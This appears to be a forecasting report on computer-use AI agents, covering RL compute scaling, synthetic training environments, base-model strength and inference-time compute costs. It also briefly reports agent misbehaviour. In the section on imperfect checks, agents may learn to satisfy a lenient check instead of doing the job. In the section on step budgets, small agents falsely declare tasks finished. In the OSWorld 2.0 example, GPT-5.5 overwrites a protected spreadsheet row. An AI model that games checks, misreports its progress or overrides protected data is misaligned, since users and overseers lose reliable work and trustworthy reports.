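The most careful study of how RL responds to more compute used mathematics problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it and described the results with a saturating curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed on held-out problems after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling the curve approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

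If B = 1, the model has made half of its possible gain at C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid, and 99% at a hundred times C_mid. The second tenfold increase takes ten times as much additional compute as the first and adds only 8% of the total gain. Extrapolating from only the middle of such a run would greatly overestimate the gain from the next increase.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. Developers can use such a fit to tell early that a run is approaching its ceiling.

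The ceiling depends on the recipe, meaning the detailed choices about how to train. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the rule for updating the model also raised it substantially. Many other choices, such as the order of the training problems, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Improvements to the recipe are mostly one-time gains, but a higher ceiling allows later compute to improve performance further.

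The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), later updated to cover this work, notes that a much larger model matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. The formula holds the model and training data fixed, so its ceiling applies to one combination of model, recipe and tasks, not to RL in general.

Computer-use runs show the same flattening. Qwen-CUA's score on the separate set of tasks peaked at 0.770 after 800 updates and was 0.762 after 1,000. The developers chose the best of many saved versions, which makes the peak look slightly better than it was. More practice on the same tasks would probably have added little. In UI-TARS-2's training on browser games, some scores rose close to human level and others stalled. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* attributes the stalls to the starting model's limited reasoning, not to a lack of training.

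Adding new tasks can raise the score at which an agent stops improving. Wang, Lu and colleagues trained the same model on sets of 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks from CUA-Gym. With the two smaller sets, the model's OSWorld-Verified score levelled off fairly close to where it began. With 12,000 tasks, the score rose highest and showed no sign of levelling off. The evidence is limited because the largest runs used a single random seed, but it fits the Qwen team's practice of refreshing the tasks and demonstrations before each new run.

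### The supply of training environments

An expert needs hours to write one task by hand, with its starting files and a reliable check. Real websites are as unreliable for practice as they were for OSWorld, and a developer can't reset them after a mistaken purchase. Developers therefore use AI agents to build the tasks and often the software used in them.

CUA-Gym contains 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, 94 of which imitate web applications. One agent prepares each task's starting state and an example of the finished work. A second agent writes the scoring script without seeing how the first produced that example. If a single agent did both jobs, its script might check whether the solver had followed that agent's own procedure instead of whether it had completed the task. The two agents repeat their work until the script distinguishes the starting state from the finished one.

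Other projects start with existing software. *Gym-Anything* (2026) describes using one agent to install and configure a program and another to audit the result from screenshots and logs. *RecreationWorld* (2026) builds tasks and automatic checks for agents that use both the screen and code. It reports initial evidence that practicing on these tasks also helps agents on outside tests.

The most elaborate environments are whole synthetic computers. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, the University of North Carolina and other institutions, describes a method that begins with an invented person who has a job, contacts and several things going on. An agent plans that person's activities day by day and adds the resulting emails, purchases, notes and files to the computer. The researchers keep a day's state only if running its program twice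 gives the same result. They produced 640 states, and by the last day the computers held an average of about 170,000 database records and 50 local files.

*「假电脑」教AI用电脑，出的题连GPT-6 Astra都做不对* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes one task in which Jordan is about to run a half marathon and wants to reconsider which watch to buy. The agent has to write a script that ranks the watches in Jordan's training notes, find the right one in an imitation of Amazon from a description of its appearance, and put it in the basket. It then has to record the choice in a diary and tell a friend in a chat program.

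Making good tasks was harder than making the computers. Agents built on three open models made six attempts at each draft task, three of them with hints. At least one of the six attempts had to succeed, and at least one of the three without hints had to fail. The scoring script and two AI judges also had to agree on every attempt. Finally, the researchers told one judge that its verdict was wrong and rejected the verdict if the judge then changed it. Only 341 of 2,551 drafts (13%) passed. GPT-6 Astra solves about 60% of the accepted tasks on the first try and failed all eight tries on 27.3% of them.

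Wang, Wu and colleagues then trained two Qwen models only on these synthetic computers, and both improved on all eight outside tests of web and computer use. None of those tests were part of the training, so the result supports the idea that agents can learn general skills in synthetic environments.

It is less clear how much the number of environments matters compared with the number of examples. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested this with demonstrations instead of RL, which would have cost too much. Spreading 3,000 examples over 80 environments instead of 10 helped modestly, and doubling the examples to 6,000 in the same 80 environments helped more. They never trained a model on 6,000 examples from only 10 environments, so their experiment doesn't show their conclusion that more examples can't replace a variety of environments.

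Agents seem to adapt closely to the conditions they practise in. The Qwen team trained Qwen-CUA to use only the screen. When they also gave it a command line on MyPCBench, a test of personal computer tasks, it took fewer turns but its score fell from 58.7 to 55.1. Aggarwal and colleagues built a system that returns screenshots within 28 milliseconds and found that such fast screenshots can make agents slower overall. An agent might see the screen before a dialog box has opened and then spend several seconds waiting. Practice with more kinds of tools and at different speeds could correct both problems.

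A more basic limit on generated tasks is that builders usually confirm a task is possible by having an existing agent complete it. This excludes tasks that no current agent can do, which a leading developer will eventually need. One way around this is to join tasks together. For long workflows, the Qwen team builds one phase at a time, checks its final state and starts the next phase from that state, so it can verify each part even if no agent can yet complete the whole.

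The checks are also imperfect. In SCALECUA, the scripts agreed with human experts on 82.5% of sampled attempts. The checks for the synthetic computers agreed with AI judges, not human experts, on 95%. Training can tolerate some errors. UI-TARS-2 improved even though it learned partly from its own model's verdicts, which too often marked failed attempts as successes. But an agent that practises against a lenient check may learn to satisfy the check instead of doing the job. Even an accurate final check can miss damage that the agent causes and then undoes before finishing.

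Much office work has no clear final state to check. A script can confirm that an invoice has the right total but can't easily judge whether a reply to an unhappy customer was tactful. *OSReward* (2026), which evaluates AI judges of computer tasks, observes that training is outgrowing checking scripts written for one task at a time. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) notes that real desktops rarely provide reliable signals that a task is complete. RL will probably advance fastest on work with checkable results, and progress elsewhere will depend more on the quality of AI judges.

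### How long RL compute can grow quickly

RL began as a small part of training. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. These figures date from 2025, and leading developers probably use a much larger share of their compute for RL now.

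Increases of that size can't continue for long. Suppose a developer starts with DeepSeek's ratio, so that RL makes up 3.6% of all training compute. If total compute grows fourfold a year and RL compute tenfold, RL's share rises to 9% after one year, 23% after two and 56% after three. After four years it would have to reach 141%, which is impossible. Once the share stops rising, RL compute can grow only as fast as the total.

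If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about the same amount of capability, slowing from tenfold to fourfold growth per year cuts the yearly gain from RL by about 40%, and slowing to twofold growth cuts it by 70%. RL would still drive progress, but extrapolating from its early expansion would overstate future gains.

RL compute for computer use may have more room to grow than RL compute as a whole, because developers divide the total among many subjects. Qwen-CUA's final run used fewer GPU-hours than R1-Zero's RL more than a year earlier, although this rough comparison omits Qwen-CUA's earlier runs and the CPUs that ran its virtual machines. A developer could still multiply its spending on computer-use practice several times without increasing its total RL budget much. But moving compute from other subjects would be another temporary boost, since it ends when there is little left to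 move.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that RL scales poorly even before it meets this limit. Using OpenAI's published charts for o1, he estimated that increasing RL training compute about 10,000-fold raises a score as much as letting the model reason 100 times longer. On this view, RL produced rapid gains because developers started with very little RL compute, and further gains will soon become too expensive.

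For a single run on fixed tasks, the saturating curves and the flattening of Qwen-CUA's final run support Ord's argument. But the saturating curves also show that a better recipe, a larger model or new tasks can change the curve, so charts for one early model aren't enough to settle the matter. The costs also differ, because a developer pays for RL once, while users pay for longer reasoning on every task. RL can reduce the cost per task too, as it did when CUA-Gym's agent learned to finish in fewer turns.

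Neither side has published a series of runs on a leading model in which RL compute rises tenfold at a time while developers keep adding harder tasks, which is the evidence that would decide the question for computer use. Until someone does, a forecaster can reasonably assume that RL will keep improving agents, but more slowly. In the earlier worked example, a continuing gain of just over 1.00 in log-odds raised an agent from 20% to 41% on a harder test. If RL supplied half of that gain, the forecast would be 36% if its contribution fell by 40%, and 32% if it fell by 70%.

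## The strength of the underlying model

Reinforcement learning (RL) strengthens what a model can already do some of the time, so its results depend on the base model. A stronger base model reads screens more accurately and has learned more about how programs behave. It also plans better, keeps track of more of the instructions and detects more of its own mistakes.

One OSWorld 2.0 workflow draws on most of these abilities. The agent has to handle purchase requests and enter the approved ones in a workbook. While it works, a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the conditions on vendors. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook's structure but missed one colleague's approval. Agents also tended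 to stick with an early decision after new messages had made it wrong.

A better model helps less when the screen changes faster than the agent can act. In a travel-booking workflow, a pop-up keeps moving, so an agent that reads the screenshot correctly still clicks where the close button used to be. Only six of the 108 workflows involve screens like this.

A stronger underlying model may make an agent better at keeping track of a whole task and repairing its own errors. XLANG Lab and collaborators conclude that progress on their test depends more on these two abilities than on larger models, but their results suggest that a stronger model helps.

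### Swapping the model inside one harness

The table shows six models that the benchmark team ran on OSWorld 2.0 with screenshots, a limit of 500 steps and one action per turn.

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | How it acted | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | Python code | Off |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | Python code | On |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | Python code | On |
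| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | Anthropic's computer-use tool | Maximum |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9% | 49.1% | Anthropic's computer-use tool | Maximum |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.5% | 49.3% | Anthropic's computer-use tool | Maximum |

Qwen 3.7-Plus completed 3 workflows and Opus 4.8 completed 20. The gap is 2.07 in log-odds, about six times what the StateAct harness added to Opus 4.8 on the same test. This figure is rough because Qwen completed so few workflows, and one more would have narrowed the gap by 0.3.

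The strongest models differ mainly in how many workflows they complete. Opus 4.8 completed five more than Opus 4.7, although their partial scores were almost identical. When both could batch their actions, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also had nearly equal partial scores, but GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the workflows and Opus 4.7 completed 18.2%.

These runs don't isolate the effect of pretraining. Qwen ran without reasoning, and the benchmark team capped MiniMax M3's output at half the length allowed for the other models. The Claude models all ran with the same tools and reasoning settings, and among them the number of completed workflows still rose from 9 to 20, or 0.92 in log-odds. But Anthropic may also have given its newer models more or better RL, including practice using computers.

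Training for computer use can produce a gap as wide as the one in the table. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-CUA completed as many workflows as Opus 4.8, while the general model Qwen3.7 completed hardly any.

Microsoft came closer to isolating the base model's effect with Fara1.5, a family of agents that it trained on the same data at different sizes and tested on web browsing. Going from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters added 14.7 percentage points on Online-Mind2Web, a test on live websites, and 7.8 points on the older WebVoyager. A larger base model therefore helps even when the computer-use training data stay the same. The experiment varied only size, though, and developers can also strengthen a base model with better data and training methods.

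### How much comes from pretraining

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining is the main source of AI progress. He describes most other methods as ways of using the intelligence that a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of data. To support this argument, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5.

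Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used OpenAI's figures to argue that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Faisal (2026) lists the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss of about 0.876 and scored 137.

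GPT-4.5, with better pretraining, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3, with additional training after pretraining, scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. The published figures don't include a model with both GPT-4.5's pretraining and o3's RL, which would show whether the two gains add up or strengthen each other. The index also combines results from different test settings and doesn't measure computer use separately.

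Pretraining progress at OpenAI has recently sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the company's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that measures of what the finished models can do have not accelerated as much. The loss figures suggest that OpenAI's base models are still improving, but they are weak evidence of how well the models understand screenshots, because OpenAI measured the loss on its own code.

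### Growth in training compute

Developers can strengthen a base model by training it with more compute. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

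That money also pays for serving customers and running experiments, so it doesn't show how fast individual training runs are growing. Anthropic's runs are smaller than outsiders had assumed. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion) to train. That figure includes RL, according to a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply in the same thread points out that the claim covers only "most" models, so the largest may have used more.

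A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million to $210 million on chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rent for $2 to $3 an hour. That is at most about half a percent of Anthropic's current annual spending, so the company could afford much larger runs. But a larger model costs more every time someone uses it, which is one reason not to make a model as large as possible. Patel and Han note that developers train leading models on far more data than would be optimal for their size, because smaller models are cheaper to run during RL and for customers.

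Spending can't keep growing fourfold a year for long. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If its spending started at about $40 billion a year and grew at that rate, it would use up the $567 billion in a little over two years. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, which leaves limits such as chip supply and the time it takes to build data centres.

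Developers may also slow down on purpose. In late November 2026, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on shared limits based partly on pretraining loss. A binding limit would change a forecast for the next year a great deal, while a single delay like Anthropic's would hardly change it.

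### Better algorithms and data

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less compute to reach the same level of capability. Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that it improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later. Kaplan wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, although he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

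Other estimates range from about threefold to 60-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold by tracking the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and it counts improvements made after pretraining. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes later models look remarkably efficient by comparison. The high estimate may still accurately describe how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, but it is a poor guide to how quickly the best models improve.

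Algorithmic progress could slow if researchers run out of large improvements. One such improvement, a better balance between model size and training data, came from correcting a single mistake in 2022, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

Data could run short too. In small-scale experiments, Patel and Han found that better data had contributed more than better model designs. They point out that the internet is not growing fast enough to supply the same gains again, and that filtering a fixed collection can improve it only so much. Synthetic data may solve this problem, but they didn't test it, and they have no specific reason to expect progress to stall. Their results may also exaggerate the value of careful filtering for large models, which have more capacity to absorb mediocre text.

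A slowdown in compute could also slow algorithmic progress. Many new designs, like the Transformer, save more compute in larger training runs (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*), so developers would gain less from them if their runs stayed small. Researchers also need compute to test new ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds this dependence into a model of the time horizon, the length of task that an agent can complete at a given success rate. In the model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. The model assumes that AI will not speed up algorithmic research enough to make up for scarcer compute.

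The effect of a slowdown depends heavily on this link. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become six times as efficient, so effective compute grows 24-fold. Suppose also that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. If compute growth falls to twofold and algorithms keep their pace, effective compute grows 12-fold and the yearly gain in capability shrinks by 22%. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, the gain shrinks by half. In the earlier worked example, continuing growth took an agent from 20% to 41% on a harder test. The first slowdown would lower that forecast to 35% and the second to 29%, assuming that all the growth came from effective compute.

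### A small model with a high score

The main evidence against the importance of a large, strong base model comes from Yutori, which keeps the copies of the OSWorld leaderboards. Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026) introduces a 27-billion-parameter model that reached a partial score of 65.2% on OSWorld 2.0, at a much lower price per task than leading models. On Yutori's leaderboard, n2 is less than a point behind Claude Fable 5 and more than ten points ahead of Opus 4.8.

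Targeted training could explain the score. Over two months, Yutori generated more than 10,000 tasks across hundreds of applications, each with a check on the result. It trained n2 on demonstrations and with RL, then designed the next tasks based on the new model's failures. Once the model could reliably solve a task, Yutori moved it from RL to the demonstrations and replaced it with a harder one. If targeted training explains most of the score, developers can make a lot of progress on computer use without a larger base model.

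But a small model can still be strong. Better algorithms and data let a 27-billion-parameter model do things that once took a far larger one, so part of n2's success may come from progress in pretraining. Yutori hasn't said which base model it used for n2, though it reported that an earlier Navigator, n1, started from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL. Size isn't the only factor, since Salesforce's slightly larger SFR-CUA scored only 7.6% when it worked alone.

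Another possibility is that n2 learned from the outputs of larger models. Yutori used computer-use agents to explore software and test its tasks, but it doesn't name them or say whose attempts it used as demonstrations. If the demonstrations came from leading models, n2 shows how cheaply a follower can copy existing skills, but it doesn't show that a developer could advance the frontier in the same way.

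Yutori may also have fitted the model to the test, perhaps unintentionally. OSWorld 2.0 came out in late June 2026 and n2 in late August, so Yutori generated its tasks while the test was public. XLANG Lab and collaborators warn that agents may learn to exploit peculiarities of the test's self-hosted websites. n2 also scored 85.3% on OSWorld-Verified and 83.1% on MacAgentBench, a test of macOS tasks, which makes a narrow fit to OSWorld 2.0 less likely. But those tests are public too, and Yutori reported all the scores itself.

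An independent run on unpublished workflows, in software that Yutori did not use for training, would be the best check of whether n2 was fitted to the public test. If n2's score fell much more than the large models' scores, its public score would be a poor guide to its ability. To measure how much n2 gained from larger models, Yutori could repeat the training without those models' attempts. It could also give the same training to a weaker and a stronger base model, as Microsoft did with models of different sizes, to see how much the base model matters.

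Yutori should also publish n2's binary completion rate. Muse Spark 1.3 has a partial score similar to n2's and completes 32.0% of the workflows, but a small model might do as much of each workflow and still make mistakes that keep it from finishing.

For now, the most likely explanation seems to be targeted training and a capable small base model, perhaps with some help from larger models. Every model above n2 on Yutori's leaderboard is a general model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta, so a strong base model still appears to help at the top.

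### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of a general index

GPT-6 Astra's results also suggest that computer use can improve separately from general ability. The table compares the model with its predecessor, using scores OpenAI published at launch.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, offline subset, partial score | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% |
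| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Scores on the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of general ability, barely changed. Claude Opus 5 scored 63.1 on the index, higher than Astra, but scored lower than Astra on the offline subset. OpenAI says it combined advances in computer use with targeted training for professional environments, which could explain why Astra improved so much more on these tasks than on the index.

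The index also may not reflect a real improvement in general ability. Astra's score rose from 83.0% to 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work. OpenAI credits pretraining, RL and alignment work together and doesn't separate their effects. A forecaster who used the index to measure capability in the logistic model would have expected almost no progress on OSWorld 2.0 from this release. Results on computer-use tests are therefore a better starting point where they exist.

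## Compute spent while the agent works

Training fixes what a model can do before its release, but users can still choose how much inference compute to use on each task by letting the model reason longer, take more steps or make repeated attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) describes longer reasoning as deepening one line of thought and repeated attempts as widening the search.

### Longer reasoning

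Before each action, a model can write out its reasoning in tokens, the word fragments that models read and produce. With more tokens, it can reread an instruction or compare a receipt with a bank record before filling in a form. Most developers let users choose an effort level, from low to maximum.

Aggarwal and colleagues ran several models at different effort levels on 50 OSWorld tasks and 52 OSWorld 2.0 tasks. The scores below include partial credit, and the costs and times are averages per OSWorld 2.0 task.

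| Model | Effort | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0 | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | 91.6% | 35.3% | $1.88 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium | 91.6% | 59.9% | $2.91 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | High | 87.6% | 60.2% | $5.02 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 90.8% | 68.2% | $6.34 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 89.6% | 67.2% | $6.52 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | High | 89.6% | 75.0% | $7.39 | 15 |
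| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 91.6% | 76.9% | $8.18 | 21 |

Extra reasoning made no clear difference on the short tasks, where scores differed by one or two tasks out of 50. On the long tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash gained almost 25 points between low and medium effort, then almost nothing between medium and high, although high effort cost 72% more. Astra made its largest gain between medium and high.

Too little reasoning can also waste money. An older model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored 33.6% on the short tasks at low effort and 57.6% at medium, while its cost per task fell from $1.40 to $0.59. At low effort it repeated actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet through key combinations, and needed far more turns than at medium.

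These are partial scores, but Snorkel AI's *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard also gives binary completion rates for Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels. It lists two results for each level without labeling the difference, but the scores fall into two series. In the series that contains the 31.4% result from earlier sections, completion rises from 22.3% at low effort to 25.3%, 29.0%, 30.2% and 31.4% at maximum. The gain is 0.47 in log-odds, not far below the 0.57 gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

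In the other series, completion rises from 18.8% to 44.3%. Its top partial score, 77.67%, matches the score that Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) gives for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.1, a newer release of the test. The same model at the same effort therefore completed about 13 percentage points more of the newer release's tasks than of the older one's, so the 44.3% doesn't belong on a trend line that began with the June results.

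### More steps

In Snorkel AI's results for Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action per turn, extra completions became much more expensive at the largest step budget. With 150 steps, the model completed 5 of the 108 workflows, and the whole run cost about $1,030. With 300 steps it completed 14 for $2,470, so each extra completion cost about $160. With 500 steps it completed 15 and, according to Steel.dev, the run cost about $3,870, so the one extra completion cost around $1,400.

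GPT-5.5's completion rate was the same with budgets of 150, 300 and 500 steps. A run cost $1,880 with 150 steps and about $2,750 with 300 or 500. The 150-step limit therefore reduced the cost by almost a third, although the partial score fell from 49.5% to 46.7%.

Small models gain even less from extra steps. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (Lee and Choi, 2026) tested four models small enough to run on one graphics card. Raising the limit from 15 to 100 steps barely improved most of their OSWorld scores. The agents ran out of steps less often but more often declared success when the task wasn't finished. A model that doesn't notice its mistake will use the extra steps to continue with the wrong approach.

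Showing these models more of their own history was a better use of computation, up to a point. Average success rose from about 18% with no earlier screenshots to over 25% with one and 28.6% with four, then fell to 27.2% with eight.

### Several attempts and a selector

Repeated attempts help when an agent succeeds on some tries and fails on others. A selector then has to find a good attempt without access to the benchmark's scoring script.

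*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the selector behind Agent S3's record of December 2025. A model compares the screenshots before and after each action in an attempt and writes down what changed. It zooms in on the area around each click, because an agent may proceed as if it had pressed "Save" when it missed the button. Another model compares the accounts of all the attempts and picks one attempt.

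Making ten attempts at each task instead of one raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.6% to 69.9%. One attempt cost $0.72, so ten cost $7.20, plus a smaller amount for describing and judging them. The extra $6.48 per task raised the success rate by 7.3 percentage points, so each additional completed task cost about $89. The median task in the test takes a person two minutes.

On the 159 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, the selector chose a successful one 78.4% of the time according to OSWorld's scripts, and 92.8% after people reviewed the disputed cases. Comparing attempts directly worked better than grading each one separately. With ten attempts by the weaker GPT-5 Mini, the comparing judge achieved a success rate of 60.2%, while a judge that graded attempts separately achieved 50.4%, hardly better than the 49.8% average for a single attempt.

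Drawing attempts from more models doesn't help if the selector can't pick out the successful ones. With one attempt each from four models, at least one attempt succeeded on 80.5% of tasks, but the selected attempts succeeded on only 68.4%. With two attempts each from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, at least one succeeded on slightly fewer tasks (79.1%), but the selected attempts succeeded on more (71.6%). *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents doing other kinds of work show the same gap between producing a correct attempt and recognising it.

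An agent can also vote on each action instead of each attempt, by proposing several next actions and taking the most common one. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), voting among ten proposals raised success on a set of web tasks from 38.8% to 43.2%. With 20 proposals, success was 0.2 points lower than with ten.

The most recent result on repeated attempts suggests that they no longer help leading agents on short tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 OSWorld tasks. It fully completed 87.2% of them in an average run and 88.0% at least once in five runs, so always choosing the best of the five runs would have added less than a percentage point. Six tasks failed every time, 42 succeeded every time, and two varied. If failures had been random, a task would have had only about a 0.003% chance (0.128⁵) of failing all five times. *OfficeQA Pro*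 (2026), a test of questions about a large collection of documents, also reports that stronger agents gain less from voting because their answers agree more often.

Repeated attempts are also hard to use outside a test. Each one must start from the same state, which is easy on a virtual machine but not in a live email account, where ten attempts could send ten emails. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem. The agent rehearses its attempts against a model that predicts how the software would respond, then carries out only the most promising one in the real software. On AppWorld, a test in which agents call programs directly instead of using the screen, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 52.3% with one rehearsal to 55.9% with two, 59.5% with four, 62.4% with eight and 65.3% with sixteen. Each doubling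 added 2.9 to 3.6 points, with little sign of levelling off. Predicting the response of a whole desktop would be much harder than predicting the results of these program calls.

### The June 2026 sweep of OSWorld 2.0

The benchmark team's first tests of OSWorld 2.0 covered many combinations of model, effort and step budget. The paper *OSWORLD 2.0* compares their scores with the output tokens used per workflow. GPT-5.5 completed 13% to 14% of the workflows with about 37,000 tokens, Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% with about 150,000, and Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% with about 225,000. GPT-5.5 used fewer than 3,000 tokens for each percentage point, while the Opus models used about 25,000 to 30,000 more tokens for each point above GPT-5.5's score.

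Partial scores flattened much sooner. GPT-5.5 scored 49.5%, and Opus 4.8 reached only 54.8% with six times as many tokens. Strong agents pass the easier checks with little computation, so extra computation goes mostly into the last few checks, which add little to a partial score. For example, if an agent has passed 26 of a workflow's 27 equally weighted checks, passing the last one raises the workflow's partial score from 96% to 100% but changes its binary score from failure to success.

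Both comparisons vary the model as well as the amount of computation, so they don't show how much one model gains from extra tokens. When Snorkel AI changed only the effort level of Opus 5, the partial score rose from 54.9% to 68.3%, a gain of 0.57 in log-odds and slightly more than the gain in binary completion. The early flattening in June therefore probably reflects differences between GPT-5.5 and the Claude models as well as the way the test counts partial credit.

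If the June curve held at 30,000 tokens per point, going from 20.6% of workflows completed to 50% would take almost 900,000 more tokens, for a total of about 1.1 million. Each attempt would cost around $360 if the price rose in proportion. Newer models soon did better than this curve predicted. In Aggarwal and colleagues' test, Opus 5 at low effort earned a partial score of 52.1% with 31,000 tokens, at $10 per workflow. Opus 4.8 had cost $72 for a similar partial score. The two runs used different task subsets, but that can hardly explain a sevenfold difference in price.

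### Cost per completed task

A user who wants finished work also pays for the failed attempts, so the average cost per completed workflow is the price of an attempt divided by the binary completion rate. For Opus 4.8 in June, this was $72.40 / 0.206, or $351.

Dividing again by 1.6 hours, the median time a skilled person needs, gives a rough break-even hourly wage, above which the agent is cheaper.

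| Agent | Price per attempt | Binary completion | Cost per completed workflow | Break-even hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | $72.40 | 20.6% | $351 | $220 |
| GPT-5.5, June 2026 | $25.50 | 13.0% | $196 | $123 |
| MiniMax M3, June 2026 | $2.40 | 4.6% | $52 | $33 |
| StateAct with Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | $7.80 | 26.9% | $29 | $18 |
| Sai, August 2026 | $15.70 | 28.25% | $56 | $35 |
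| Sai on OSWorld 2.1, October 2026 | $14.34 | 41.7% | $34 | $21 |

The difference between Opus 4.8's two rows comes from StateAct, Yang and colleagues' code-first harness.

These break-even wages are too low. Agents tend to complete the shorter workflows, so each success saves less than 1.6 hours. If the workflows that Sai completed in August would take a person 48 minutes on average, its break-even wage doubles to about $70.

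Someone also has to find out which attempts failed. MiniMax M3 looks as cheap as Sai in the table, but a user would have to examine about 22 results to find one that was right. If checking a result takes v hours, the break-even wage becomes

w = c / (1.6p − v)

where c is the price of an attempt and p is the completion rate. With 15 minutes of checking, Sai's August figure rises from $35 to $78. GPT-5.5 saves an average of only 1.6 × 0.13 hours per attempt, or 12.5 minutes, so it wouldn't break even at any wage. Sai's higher completion rate in October makes checking much easier to afford, and its figure with 15 minutes of checking is $34.

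The calculation errs in the other direction by giving no value to unfinished work. A person may be able to correct a nearly complete expense claim in a few minutes. But if the mistake is hidden, finding it could take longer than starting again.

Simular produced both Sai results and the prices itself. It has published recordings of every OSWorld 2.1 run, so others can check the completions more easily than the costs. The fall from $56 to $34 is also weak evidence of progress in Sai, because Opus 5's completion rate rose by a similar amount on the newer release.

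### Prices and speed

Agents used to be slow as well as expensive. OSWorld-Human, a 2025 study by Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, found that agents took longer than human reference runs on OSWorld, according to Aggarwal and colleagues. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured agents' speed the same year. With GPT-5, the harness Agent S2 took an average of 39 minutes per task and succeeded on 48.8%. Agent S3 took 15 minutes and succeeded on 62.6%, largely because it dropped a separate planning layer.

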